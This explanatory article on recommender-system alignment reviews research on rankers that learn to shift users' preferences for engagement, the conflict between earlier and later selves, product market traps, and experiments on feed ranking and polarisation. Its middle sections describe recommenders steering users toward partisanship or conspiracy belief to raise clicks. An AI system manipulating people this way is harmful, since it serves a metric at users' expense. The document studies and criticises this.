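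Retraining can have a similar effect without anyone comparing versions. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider a ranker that picks one item at a time but predicts a long-term measure for each. YouTube's ranker did this in 2016, when it predicted watch time for the whole session. The operator deploys the ranker, records what happens, retrains it on the records and deploys it again. Carroll and colleagues prove that if the predictions are accurate enough, repeating this cycle leads to the same result as planning for the long-term measure directly.

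The moderate user illustrates why. Suppose the ranker predicts clicks over the next ten visits. In the first records, another partisan post leads to more clicks only from people who are one visit away from conversion, so the retrained ranker converts them. In the next records, it also leads to more clicks from people two visits away, because the current ranker will complete their conversion. After five rounds, the same is true of moderates. Carroll and colleagues note that in real systems, long-term predictions are hard to get right, users and content keep changing, and platforms filter and rearrange what the ranker picks. Nobody has studied how much this weakens the effect.

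Whether a recommender has an incentive to change its users can depend on where the system boundary is drawn. A short-sighted ranker may have no such incentive, while the larger system that includes the company's testing and retraining does have one. Making the ranker more short-sighted would therefore achieve little if managers kept choosing versions by six-month retention.

A short horizon has dangers too. Clickbait raises clicks today but erodes trust later, so only a system optimized over a longer horizon has an incentive to avoid it. This was one of YouTube's motives for trying longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues conclude that lengthening the horizon can remove one kind of harmful influence and introduce another. In their hypothetical case, a recommender stops using clickbait but learns to make people addicted.

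### Simulated users and a penalty for changing them

Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) simulated the steering problem and tested a remedy in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. The simulation represents each user's preferences and each item as directions on a circle. An item has the most value to a user when the directions match and negative value when they are opposed. Users start near 130°, and their preferences drift towards whatever they expect the feed to offer. By design, users choose less randomly when their preferences are around 80° and 270°, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving them there.

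One recommender maximised immediate engagement, while another learned by trial and error to maximise engagement over the long run. The long-run recommender moved people away from their starting positions and concentrated them in one region of the circle. The immediate-engagement recommender did the same to a lesser degree, even though its objective did not reward planning such a change.

The proposed remedy scores the items people choose against three sets of preferences: those they have at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed with a random feed, which stands in for having no recommender. The recommender then maximises the sum of the three scores, so it gains little from changing people in ways that only their new preferences would favour.

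| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under a random feed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender scores higher than the short-sighted one when judged by users' preferences at the time, but lower when judged by their initial preferences. Adding the penalty raises the sum from 6.33 to 16.05. The recommender was trained on the same sum used to measure its success, so this gain is less impressive than it looks. The penalty also cut engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. The researchers call this loss slight, but it is about 30%, and few companies would consider that slight.

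A real operator cannot observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues trained a second model to infer them from simulated records of what users saw and chose. They then used this model to train another recommender with the penalty. That recommender scored 15.52 on users' true preferences, almost as much as the version with perfect information. The inferred scores were less reliable for the recommender without a penalty, which the model estimated at 7.17 when its true sum was 3.36. The model still ranked the two recommenders correctly, which is what an operator would need to choose between them.

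A harder problem for the method is that its baseline, a random feed, also influences people. In Kalra's trial in India, a random feed showed more toxic posts to the users who had previously seen the fewest. The method also penalizes welcome changes, such as when someone with no interest in chemistry develops one. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback and say their list of safe changes is incomplete. They also acknowledge that they set up the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, which may not be true of every real platform.

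### Evidence from real platforms

There is little direct evidence that a recommender in use has learned to change people to get more clicks. Russell told the World Economic Forum that the available data were suggestive but not conclusive, because the companies keep the records that could settle the question to themselves. He said even Facebook's oversight board could not see them. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice, and in their 2024 paper they still treated it as an open question whether real recommenders learn harmful long-term strategies.

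There is better evidence that feeds can change people at all. Alternative rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge slightly reduced partisan hostility, and in a browser experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, people who saw fewer toxic posts wrote less toxic ones. But researchers chose how to change the feeds in both experiments, so neither tested whether a platform's own system had learned to change people because doing so improves the metric it optimizes. The small effect on hostility is also some reason to doubt that feeds can easily remake people's politics, although these rankings were not designed to do so as effectively as possible.

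A feed that grows more extreme the longer someone uses it would fit Russell's argument, but also simpler explanations. The ranker may be detecting a taste the person already had. Or it may be rewarding angry replies, as X's former head of product said X's ranker once did, while people's views stay the same. Authors may also be writing more extreme posts for everyone.

A company could separate these explanations with an experiment. It would survey users' views, randomly assign each user to a recommender with a short or a long horizon, and survey them again some months later. If Russell's argument is right, the long-horizon recommender would move users towards views that bring more clicks. If the recommender only found better items for them, their clicks would rise but their views would stay the same.

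The argument applies most directly to recommenders that learn from long-term results. Carroll and colleagues (2022) report growing interest in this kind of training, with notable work at YouTube and Meta and significant gains in performance. These systems have the incentive Russell describes whenever changing their users would improve those results. It is unknown whether they act on it, or how strongly. *Human Compatible* counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences of click-maximising algorithms, which goes far beyond this evidence. The later *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* suggests only that the effect may be contributing to polarisation and extremism.

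### Russell's alternative standard

Russell objects to giving machines any fixed objective, including a better measure of engagement. He proposes three principles instead: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, uses both "preferences" and "behaviour" broadly. Preferences are a person's ranking of complete futures, so they cover more than which post to read next. Behaviour includes requests, commands and inaction as well as choices. He also warns against reading choices too literally, because a machine designed on the assumption that people are perfectly rational might infer that the loser of a chess game had wanted to lose.

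A recommender that is uncertain what a user wants has a reason to ask her. Suppose it estimates a 60% chance that she would be glad of more political videos, a gain of 2 for her, and a 40% chance that she would regret them, a loss of 1. Showing them without asking gives an average gain of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, so software that relied on the average would always show them. If it asks first and she answers correctly, it shows them only when she would be glad of them, and the average gain is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Asking is worthwhile as long as the inconvenience to her is less than 0.4. A recommender that maximises clicks could use her answer only to predict her clicks.

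Russell also reports that such a machine will generally avoid changing things when it lacks information about their value to people. This would give a recommender a reason not to alter someone's politics without information about whether they would welcome the change.

The standard has no rule for settling conflicts between people, which Russell lists among the open problems. Such conflicts are common in recommenders. Some people enjoy seeing a rival humiliated, and it is unclear whether that preference should count. Many authors want more attention than other authors get, which they cannot all have. Even when preferences are harmless, his principles cannot be used to judge a feed that helps some people at the expense of others without an added rule for combining their interests.

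They also leave open what to do when preferences change. A machine whose objective is to satisfy people's preferences could succeed by making those preferences easier to satisfy, which is close to what Russell accuses click-maximising algorithms of doing. He recognises the danger and compares it to propaganda that shapes people to suit those in power. Yet preferences must be able to change, since nobody is born with an adult's values. He asks whether a machine should help the person who exists in 2022, the person who will exist in 2035, or some average of the two.

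### The earlier self and the later self

Suppose the recommender has steered the moderate from the example into becoming a partisan who enjoys her feed, a change she would have objected to beforehand. The recommender is misaligned with her if her earlier self is the principal, but it may be aligned if her later self is, even though the system and the feed are the same in both cases. Considered judgement does not settle the matter, because the two selves could reflect carefully and still disagree.

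Carroll and colleagues analyse a case of this kind, in which a recommender can turn a man named Bob into a believer in conspiracy theories by showing them to him. Bob currently wants never to see them, even if he were to become a believer, but as a believer he would always want to see them. The first exposure counts as −100 by his present preferences, and each later one counts as +100 by his new ones. Three exposures therefore total +100, compared with 0 for leaving him alone, so a recommender that maximises the sum of his satisfaction at each moment will convert him.

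The researchers compare eight notions of alignment that such a recommender could follow. The table applies each to Bob, assuming he does not yet believe in conspiracies.

| Preferences that judge the feed | Does the recommender show Bob conspiracy theories? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| His at each moment, added up | Yes | Favours changing him if the later gains are large enough |
| His at the end | Yes | Ignores everything he wanted before |
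| His at the start | No | Can hold him to views he would have outgrown |
| Those he would have had without the system | No | Gives up on helping him improve on them |
| His at each moment, with any influence on him forbidden | No | Often leaves the system nothing to do |
| His at present, for the next step only | No | Still permits clickbait |
| One set chosen as correct | Depends on the set | Someone has to choose it |
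| All his possible selves, none of whom may end up worse off than without the system | No | Often leaves the system nothing to do |

Favouring the earlier self seems safest for Bob only because he starts out as a non-believer. If he were already a believer when the operator recorded his preferences, the recommender would follow the same rule by continuing to show him conspiracy theories and drawing him back if he began to doubt them. The rule can also make someone miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A machine that followed his earlier preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there.

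A stranger flaw of adding up satisfaction over time is that it can override what both selves prefer. In another of the researchers' examples, a person's original self scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Influence creates a new self that scores them at 25 and 20, so both selves would rather be left alone. Yet continued influence brings 20 per step after the first, while leaving the original self alone brings only 5, so the total is higher with influence. Adding these scores assumes that the two selves' scores are on the same scale, just as adding up gains across different people does.

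The numbers alone are also not enough to identify which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable. A personal trainer who nudges a tired client into exercise also overrides what the client wants now, but the client may be grateful later. The trainer differs from the conspiracy feed partly in how the change comes about and whether the person agreed to it, since someone who hires a trainer has asked to be changed. The researchers acknowledge that their model is limited because it does not let people state preferences about how their own preferences should change.

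The rule in the last row of the table avoids choosing between selves by requiring all of them to accept the result. It still permits some influence. In one example, a person cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and every possible self agrees that staying stuck would be worst, so a machine may encourage either career. For a recommender, the rule does not permit turning the moderate into a partisan, but it might allow a feed that gradually teaches someone to follow scientific arguments, if both the beginner and the expert would prefer that feed to having no recommender.

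When a user's earlier and later selves disagree, anyone judging whether the recommender is aligned with "the user" has to specify which self they mean. Operators tend to consult the later self without deciding to. A satisfaction survey reaches people who have already spent months with the feed and misses those who disliked the change and left. A recommender that had turned its users into people who like what it offers would do well in such a survey. An operator could give more weight to the earlier self by asking new users how they would and would not like to change, then asking again later in case they have changed their minds for good reasons of their own.

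## Users as a group and the wider public

A platform can be worth using for each of its users and still leave many of them worse off than if it did not exist. Suppose Ben's classmates arrange their parties on Instagram. He might prefer that everyone quit and arrange them some other way, but if he quits alone, he stops hearing about the parties. So he stays, which makes it a little harder for the others to leave.

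Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, call this a product market trap. Let u(1, X) be what a person gets from using a platform when a share X of other people use it, and u(0, X) what they get from staying off it. If nobody uses the platform, everyone gets 0. For a free platform,

value of being on it, given that others are = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

value of its existence = u(1, X)

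A person is in the trap when they benefit from being on the platform but would be better off if it didn't exist. This requires u(0, X) to be below zero, so other people's use must harm those who stay off. Economists who measure the benefits of social media usually assume that u(0, X) is zero, which rules out the trap.

### What students would pay for everyone to leave

In 2023, Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students on what terms they would deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Students considered leaving alone, leaving after the researchers had offered to pay the other participants at their university to leave, and leaving together with all the other participants. In the last case, they could either ask for a payment or give one up to make the joint exit happen.

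The researchers gave students a reason to answer honestly. A computer would draw an offer at random, and a student could receive it only if they had said they would accept that amount or less. A student who would accept $40 but said $80 would therefore miss a $60 offer they would have liked.

| Average valuation of four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users need to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
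| Payment users need once others have been asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| What users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| What non-users would pay for everyone to leave | $65 | $39 |

Some press coverage gives higher figures. For example, UNSW's *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (2026) cites $59 for quitting TikTok alone and $28 for everyone quitting. These figures match those in a 2023 draft of the paper.

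If a campus where nobody uses TikTok is set at $0, a typical user, based on the averages, would value staying on the app at −$24. Leaving while others stay would be $55 worse, at −$79.

| | Others stay | Others leave |
|---|---|---|
| User stays | −$24 | $39 |
| User leaves | −$79 | $0 |

This user does better by staying whatever the others do, but everyone would be $24 better off if they all left. This is a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement to quit together would be fragile because each person could gain by going back, and Bursztyn and colleagues doubt that coordination alone would end the trap. The $39 figure is approximate because some of the others would have refused to leave and students also have friends elsewhere.

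TikTok is worth having for a single user who takes everyone else's behaviour as given, but not for its users as a group, at least on average.

### What the valuations can and cannot show

The verdict for Instagram users depends on how one combines their answers. The average user would pay $6 for everyone to leave, so adding up the valuations favours leaving. But only 46% would pay anything, and the median user would need to be paid $10, so a vote would favour staying. On TikTok, 60% of users would pay, so both methods favour leaving.

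The order of the two platforms reversed when the researchers asked whether students would prefer to live in a world without the platform. 57% of Instagram users said yes, compared with 33% of TikTok users. Many people might welcome four weeks without TikTok on campus and still want it to exist. The payments measure how much students value a short break shared with fellow students, which is a poor guide to how much they value the platform's existence.

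The students were also not a random sample of users. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users who began the survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Among the Instagram users who declined, 39% wanted a world without the platform. Including them lowers the overall share from a majority to about 47%.

When non-users are included, the average student would pay $43 for everyone to leave TikTok. But non-users made up almost half of the final TikTok sample, compared with a third of the students who began the survey. Weighting the responses to match the original shares lowers the average to about $38. The Instagram figure for non-users is much less certain because it comes from 25 people.

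The researchers had said they would carry out a joint exit if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, but they never reached that share, so no exit took place. Participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of reaching it at 45% on average, so many were valuing an event they did not expect. However, the negative values probably don't come only from the wording or a dislike of technology companies, because users placed a positive value on the existence of map apps when asked the same questions.

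The valuations are weak evidence about the ranker because students were judging the whole platform, including their friends' presence on it. A chronological feed could trap them too. The scenario in which nobody uses Instagram is also not a feed that Instagram could deliver. The results therefore support a verdict on the platform and its users together, but they don't show whether a different ranking would serve those users better.

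A ranker could still deepen the trap. Suppose a new ranking shows more posts about events that absent people missed, and that this costs TikTok users $2 each and people who stay off $10. The value of being on the platform would rise from $55 to $63, while the value of its existence would fall from −$24 to −$26. Fewer people would leave, and the operator would probably count the change as a success. The policy brief *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) favours restrictions on design features that increase the fear of being left out. Among users who wanted a world without the platform, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave that fear as a reason for staying. Nobody has measured how much of it comes from ranking. A third of the TikTok users in this group mentioned addiction, which is a conflict within one person and could occur even if nobody else used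 the app.

### Three experiments on political attitudes

Feeds can also harm non-users politically, because someone who has never opened X still lives under a government that its users help to elect. When critics call feeds misaligned with society, they often mean that ranking makes citizens more hostile, extreme or misinformed. Testing this claim requires comparing the ranked feed with some other feed.

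The largest test was on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) switched some consenting users to a feed with the newest posts first and left the others with the usual ranking. The team had expected the chronological feed to reduce polarisation, according to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*. The users who were switched spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Meta, which owns both platforms, took part in the research. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), a notice from the lead author's university, reports that Meta could reject a study design only on legal, privacy or feasibility grounds and could not censor findings.

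In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment without X's cooperation. They paid users to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either the ranked "For You" feed or the chronological "Following" feed. Because 24% of participants had used the chronological feed beforehand, they could measure the effect of switching the ranking on as well as off.

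The third experiment, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025), kept X's ranking except for one type of post. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which checked posts for eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, such as support for political violence. For one group, the extension moved political posts with at least four of these signs down the feed. In a parallel experiment, it added posts of this type.

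| | Guess and colleagues | Gauthier and colleagues | Piccardi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform and year | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | X, 2023 | X, 2024 |
| Comparison | Usual ranking or newest first | Usual ranking or newest first, for users of either feed | Usual ranking or the same feed with fewer or more hostile posts |
| Participants | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | 4,965 | 1,256 |
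| Length | Three months | Seven weeks | Ten days, the last seven with altered feeds |
| Hostility between parties | No significant change | No significant change | About 2 degrees less or more on a 100-degree scale |
| Other political attitudes | No significant change | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative after switching the ranking on, no significant change after switching it off | Not a main outcome |

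A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone with median opinions to about the 55th percentile. The effect was easier to see in single questions. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who moved to "For You" considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Partisanship did not change, and the effect seemed to come from Republicans and independents.

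Piccardi and colleagues measured hostility by asking people how warmly they felt towards the other party. People whose feeds had 91% fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those whose feeds had 23% more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each change, which took a week, to roughly three years of the rise in hostility among Americans, but they did not test whether it lasted. People also reported less anger and sadness while reading the less hostile feed, but this effect had disappeared by the survey after the experiment.

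### Why the results differ

The findings of the Guess and Gauthier studies are more similar than their headlines suggest. Neither found that switching the ranking off changed political attitudes, and neither found an effect on hostility between parties. Gauthier and colleagues also tested switching the ranking on, which the Meta experiment did not.

The proposed explanation for the asymmetry is the accounts people follow. X's ranking showed users more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organisations. It raised the chance that a post was conservative by 20% and the chance that it was liberal by 3%. People who switched to this feed began to follow more conservative activists. If they had then gone back to the chronological feed, the share of its posts from conservative accounts would have been 60% higher than if they had never switched. Turning the ranking off after years of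 use would therefore leave much of its influence in place.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. People who had already chosen the chronological feed may differ from the majority in ways the researchers could not measure, such as a desire for control, and may react differently to the same posts. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* reports an experiment in which people gave up one of the platforms altogether. The effects on polarisation were close to zero even though participants no longer saw the accounts they followed there, so lasting follows cannot easily explain this result.

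The choice of alternative feed also matters, because a chronological feed changes many things at once and some of the changes may cancel out. On Facebook, it contained less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends, but also more political and untrustworthy content. Piccardi and colleagues had a better chance of finding an effect because they removed most posts of one type, chosen because it was likely to cause hostility. Their result shows that these posts affect people, but it doesn't show that X's ranking gives them special prominence. In their data, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but the hostile ones drew no more than moderate political posts.

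Some of the remaining difference between the studies' results could come from the platform and the year. X in 2023 had a different owner, audience and ranker from Facebook in 2020. Operators can also change a ranker during a study. Meta did so in 2020 with emergency measures around the election, so the comparison group did not have the usual ranking for the whole study.

### From an effect on attitudes to a verdict

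By the definition used so far, a feed is misaligned with the public if the operator could have delivered one that was better for the public. The Meta experiment gives little reason to think a chronological feed would have been better, since switching to one did not change people's attitudes and showed them more untrustworthy content. A related experiment, which Princeton SPIA also describes, removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds for three months. This did not reduce polarisation either, and people knew less about the news as a result.

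The claim that X could have delivered a better feed than its usual one has more support. Moving hostile posts down reduced hostility among supporters of both parties, with no significant loss of visits, time spent or likes, though there were too few participants to rule out a loss that would matter to the company. Still, if less hostility is the standard, X's ranking was misaligned with the public in the summer of 2024, but the measured difference in hostility was small.

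Gauthier and colleagues' result is the clearest evidence that a platform's own ranking changes political opinions, but it is harder to base a verdict on. Many people would disagree about whether a shift towards conservative positions is a harm or an improvement. If social alignment requires broad agreement about which results are better, the shift does not show that X's feed is socially misaligned. Someone could instead object to a company moving public opinion in any direction without people's knowledge. That objection is about how opinions may be influenced, so it would apply equally to a feed that made people more liberal.

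All three experiments also changed the feeds of some people and left the rest of the platform as it was, a limitation that matters more for the public than for any single user. Like A/B tests, they therefore miss the effect of authors adapting to the ranking. Suppose ranking adds 2 degrees of hostility through the posts it selects for each reader and 5 degrees through what authors write. Switching it off for a few thousand people would then reveal only the 2 degrees. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues on such grounds that randomised experiments are neither necessary nor sufficient to establish what social media causes. These platform-wide effects may not exist, but a null result for individuals cannot rule them out.

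### How weighting likes can favour extreme posts

Where experiments on individuals cannot reach, researchers can model the loop between ranking and behaviour. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025), in *Ranking for engagement*, a working paper from Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, do this for people who want news about a question with a true answer, such as how much good a vaccine does. Each person starts with a rough estimate, and each news item contains another. The platform ranks items by

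popularity = clicks + η × highlights

where a highlight is a like or a share and η is the weight it gets relative to a click. People click more often on items that lean their way and on items near the top. They highlight only items close to their own view, and those with extreme views do so more readily.

In this invented example, the platform ranks one moderate and one extreme item. The top item gets 20 extra clicks. Of the people who click on the moderate item, 10% highlight it, compared with 50% for the extreme item.

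| | Moderate item on top | Extreme item on top |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on moderate item | 70 | 50 |
| Clicks on extreme item | 30 | 50 |
| Highlights of moderate item | 7 | 5 |
| Highlights of extreme item | 15 | 25 |
| Total engagement | 122 | 130 |

Suppose the moderate item starts on top. If η is 1, its popularity is 77 and the extreme item's is 45, so the order stays the same. If the platform raises η to 6, the moderate item's popularity is 112 and the extreme item's is 120, so they swap places. Total engagement then rises by 7%, while clicks on the extreme item rise by two-thirds. Even if the platform later returns η to 1, the extreme item still leads by 75 to 55, because the top position has brought it more clicks and highlights.

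Germano and colleagues show that, in their full model, a higher weight η raises engagement and polarisation and makes the news people read less accurate. The weight that suits the platform best is therefore generally too high for the public. Ranking items separately for like-minded groups increases polarisation further but has little effect on accuracy.

The loss of accuracy depends on the assumption that both people's estimates and the news items cluster around the truth, so that an item far from the middle is usually wrong. The model does not cover questions on which most people are mistaken and a small minority is right. It also ranks items by the reactions they have already received, whereas X's formula uses predictions of how each viewer will react.

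The researchers studied Facebook's 2018 change to its feed, which gave more weight to shares and reactions. The change reached everyone, so its effects could include changes in what people wrote. Using surveys from Italy and the United States, they compared people who got political information from the internet, and from Facebook in particular, with people who did not. After the change, the first group became more likely to report extreme political positions, and its hostility towards other parties grew relative to the second group's. The effect on extreme positions may have taken time to appear, which could be another reason why a three-month experiment found nothing. But people were not randomly assigned to these groups, so the surveys could show the same pattern if people who follow politics online were becoming more extreme for some other reason, such as the campaigns of those years.

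## Who should count as a principal

An engagement recommender can make money for its company even when another available feed would be better for its users or the public. Experiments can show what each party gains or loses, but not whose interests should count in judging whether the recommender is aligned.

### Users, designers and society together

In the essay *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon argue that recommenders should be aligned with the values of their users. Both later worked with Jonathan Stray and others on *What are you optimizing for?* (2021), which defines the recommender alignment problem more broadly, as aligning recommendations with the goals of users, the system's designers and society as a whole.

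Two years later, in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2023) listed values that recommenders might promote, from usefulness and privacy to tolerance and environmental sustainability. They were a larger group, with members from Meta, Google, Spotify, the BBC and several universities. They ask "valuable to whom?" and answer that recommenders affect consumers, creators, platforms and people who don't use them. About 40 people discussed an early version of the list at a workshop. Almost all were based in the US, and of the 29 who had described themselves in a survey beforehand, 14 came from civil society, 8 from industry and 7 from academic institutions. The authors tried to correct for this by adding ideas from African philosophy and the feminist ethic of care, and one of their sources was a large BBC study of users. Even so, a fairly narrow group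 of professionals chose the values for a very wide set of principals.

Values on such a list can conflict within one person. Suppose a platform can infer that someone has an eating disorder, and research indicates that dieting videos would harm them. Stray and colleagues ask whether the platform may, or even must, withhold the videos if the person wants to see them. Values also conflict between people, and naming more principals doesn't resolve these conflicts. In the invented example of rankings E and V, E is worth 11 more than V to the company, 9 less to users and 3 less to outsiders. Someone who counts all three still has to decide how to weigh these figures, and the 2021 paper explicitly leaves open how to prioritise values.

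### Building a value into a ranker

Stray and colleagues are more specific about what companies already do, which they call "values engineering". A company notices a problem, trains a model on human-labelled examples to detect it, and uses the model to change the ranking. Clickbait was one of the early problems handled this way.

Designers first noticed that recommenders that ranked by clicks rewarded headlines that promised more than the article delivered. To measure this, Yahoo and Facebook used the time a reader spent on a page before coming back, and Facebook also compared clicks on a post with shares. These simple measures missed too much, so Facebook and the news app Flipboard trained classifiers on examples of clickbait that people had labelled. The last step was to adjust the recommender. Designers can do this in training, by penalizing clickbait in the model's objective, or at launch,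 by preferring new versions that show less of it. They can also remove or demote individual items when a user opens the feed.

Suppose the adjustment takes the form

score = p(click) − λ × p(clickbait)

where λ sets how heavily the ranker penalises clickbait. A misleading headline has a 30% chance of a click, and the classifier gives it a 90% chance of being clickbait. For an honest headline, the figures are 20% and 5%. With λ at 0.1, the misleading headline still ranks higher, by 0.21 to 0.195. With λ at 0.2, it ranks lower, by 0.12 to 0.19. The order changes when λ reaches 0.1/0.85, or about 0.12. People outside the company may have supplied the labels, but the company chooses λ.

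Demoting low-quality posts can benefit companies as well as users if the companies wait long enough. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on the workshop of platform experts that Milli and colleagues cite, and adds evidence from company statements and leaked files. Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. Removing the terms against clickbait and pages built to show advertisements had the biggest effect. After a month, the group was seeing about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years it was less active. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-like, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was rising relative to a comparison group. In cases like these, it hardly matters whether we count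 the company or its users as the principal, as long as we judge the company's interest over months or years.

Values engineering worked less well when the goal was vaguer. Stray's 2020 article for Partnership on AI, *Aligning AI to Human Values Means Picking the Right Metrics*, describes research that linked passive scrolling to feeling worse and active contact with friends to feeling better. Soon after that research, in 2018, Facebook changed its feed to promote "meaningful social interactions", a measure that Stray and colleagues later called an explicit proxy for well-being. Leaked documents cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggest that it was a poor proxy. A 2018 Facebook survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. In another test that year, the number of people reporting the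 highest level of satisfaction rose by only 0.5%.

Stray and colleagues point out other weaknesses in the practice. Companies deal with problems one at a time, often after they have become widespread, and a solution can create a new problem. Companies also act on the problems their designers notice, which favours the designers' own moral views and issues that affect them and people they know.

### Giving other people a say

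The 2021 paper proposes four ways to reduce the designers' influence: better measures of alignment, participation in design, interactive learning of users' values, and ranking by considered judgement.

Governments already measure well-being by combining self-reports with statistics, and a shared set of measures would make recommenders easier to compare. The paper's example of participation is a service whose volunteers deliver donated food. Drivers, donors, recipients and staff helped build models of their own preferences, and the models then voted on how to match deliveries. According to Stray and colleagues, this improved the distribution of food, and people saw the new system as fairer.

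In interactive learning, the software learns what users value through continuing exchanges with them. The sliders that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested are one example. However, on most platforms only a few percent of users touch the ranking controls. Cunningham and colleagues also report a large effect of the default at Meta, where 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to opt in, and 35% left them hidden when they had to opt out. To learn users' considered judgement, the 2021 paper suggests showing people a summary of their past month on the platform, giving them time to reflect, and asking how well it matches their goals.

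Platforms already use simpler questions. On Facebook Reels, a feed of short videos, Meta asks random viewers to answer "How well does this video match your interests?" on a five-point scale, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). A model based on the answers now helps choose videos. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that the model increased engagement, retention and satisfaction, so users and the company both seem to have gained.

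Such models may predict users' survey answers only weakly. At the workshop, one platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which accounts for only 4% of the variation (0.2² = 0.04). Such a model can still help a ranker that chooses among thousands of items, but a company that uses it has not given its users control of the ranking.

### One experiment judged for several principals

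The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which Stray led, measured outcomes for companies, users and the public in the same experiment. The table gives the average effects of the five alternative rankings.

| Principal | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Active time on the site | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Reddit | Active time on the site | −0.20 minutes a day |
| X | Active time on the site | +0.32 minutes a day |
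| Users | Index of good experiences on the platforms | −0.038 standard deviations |
| The public | Index of hostility between parties | −0.027 standard deviations |

Stray and colleagues conclude that we cannot assume every platform is on the Pareto frontier of what is good for business and what is good for society. A feed is on this frontier if no other feed would be better for one party without being worse for another. If time on the site is a fair measure of X's interests, the alternative feeds were better for both X and the public. But users reported slightly worse experiences with them, so the alternatives were not better for everyone if we also count users.

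One of the five rankings may be an exception. It promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, which reduced hostility by 0.042 standard deviations without significantly worsening people's experience, and it appears to have increased time spent on X. If these estimates are right, X could have delivered a feed that was better for the company and the public, and little or no worse for users. Where such a feed exists, the current one is misaligned with everyone who would gain from the switch, whichever of them counts as the principal.

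Another ranking added news from reputable outlets. It reduced hostility by 0.044 standard deviations but worsened people's experience by 0.068. Whether it counts as aligned therefore depends on whether the principal is the public or the users. These comparisons are tentative because the experiment was too small to distinguish reliably between individual rankings.

### Creators, advertisers and voting

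Music streaming shows why creators might count as principals. Spotify has to satisfy both listeners and artists to keep them. Recommenders often concentrate attention on a few stars, and Spotify has responded by defining a playlist as fair if it contains songs by artists at different levels of popularity. Artists' interests conflict with each other as well as with listeners'. If a playlist has 30 places and the operator reserves 10 for little-known artists, better-known artists can no longer compete for those 10. Calling a recommender "aligned with creators" therefore requires a rule for combining creators' conflicting interests.

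The four groups that Stray and colleagues listed in 2023 do not include advertisers, although advertisers fund most large social platforms. Leaving them out is easier to defend if the system is only the software that ranks posts, because a separate recommender with its own objective often chooses the advertisements. But advertisers can influence the ranking of posts too. Cunningham and colleagues write that platforms care about content quality partly to satisfy advertisers.

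Users care about what other people see, for example when they flag a post as misinformation. Counting users as principals therefore brings in some concern for the public, but it also gives each user a stake in everyone else's feed.

Social choice theory studies rules for combining conflicting preferences. Craig Boutilier, a Google researcher who co-wrote the 2023 paper, has worked with colleagues on applying it to recommenders. The food delivery service used one such rule, the Borda count, in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it.

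In this invented vote, five groups choose between E and V. The company and its advertisers prefer E, while creators, users and outsiders prefer V, so V wins by 3 points to 2. The company then adds a third option, F, a slightly worse copy of E.

| Groups | Ranking | Points for E | Points for V | Points for F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company and advertisers | E, F, V | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Creators, users and outsiders | V, E, F | 3 | 6 | 0 |
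| Total | | 7 | 6 | 2 |

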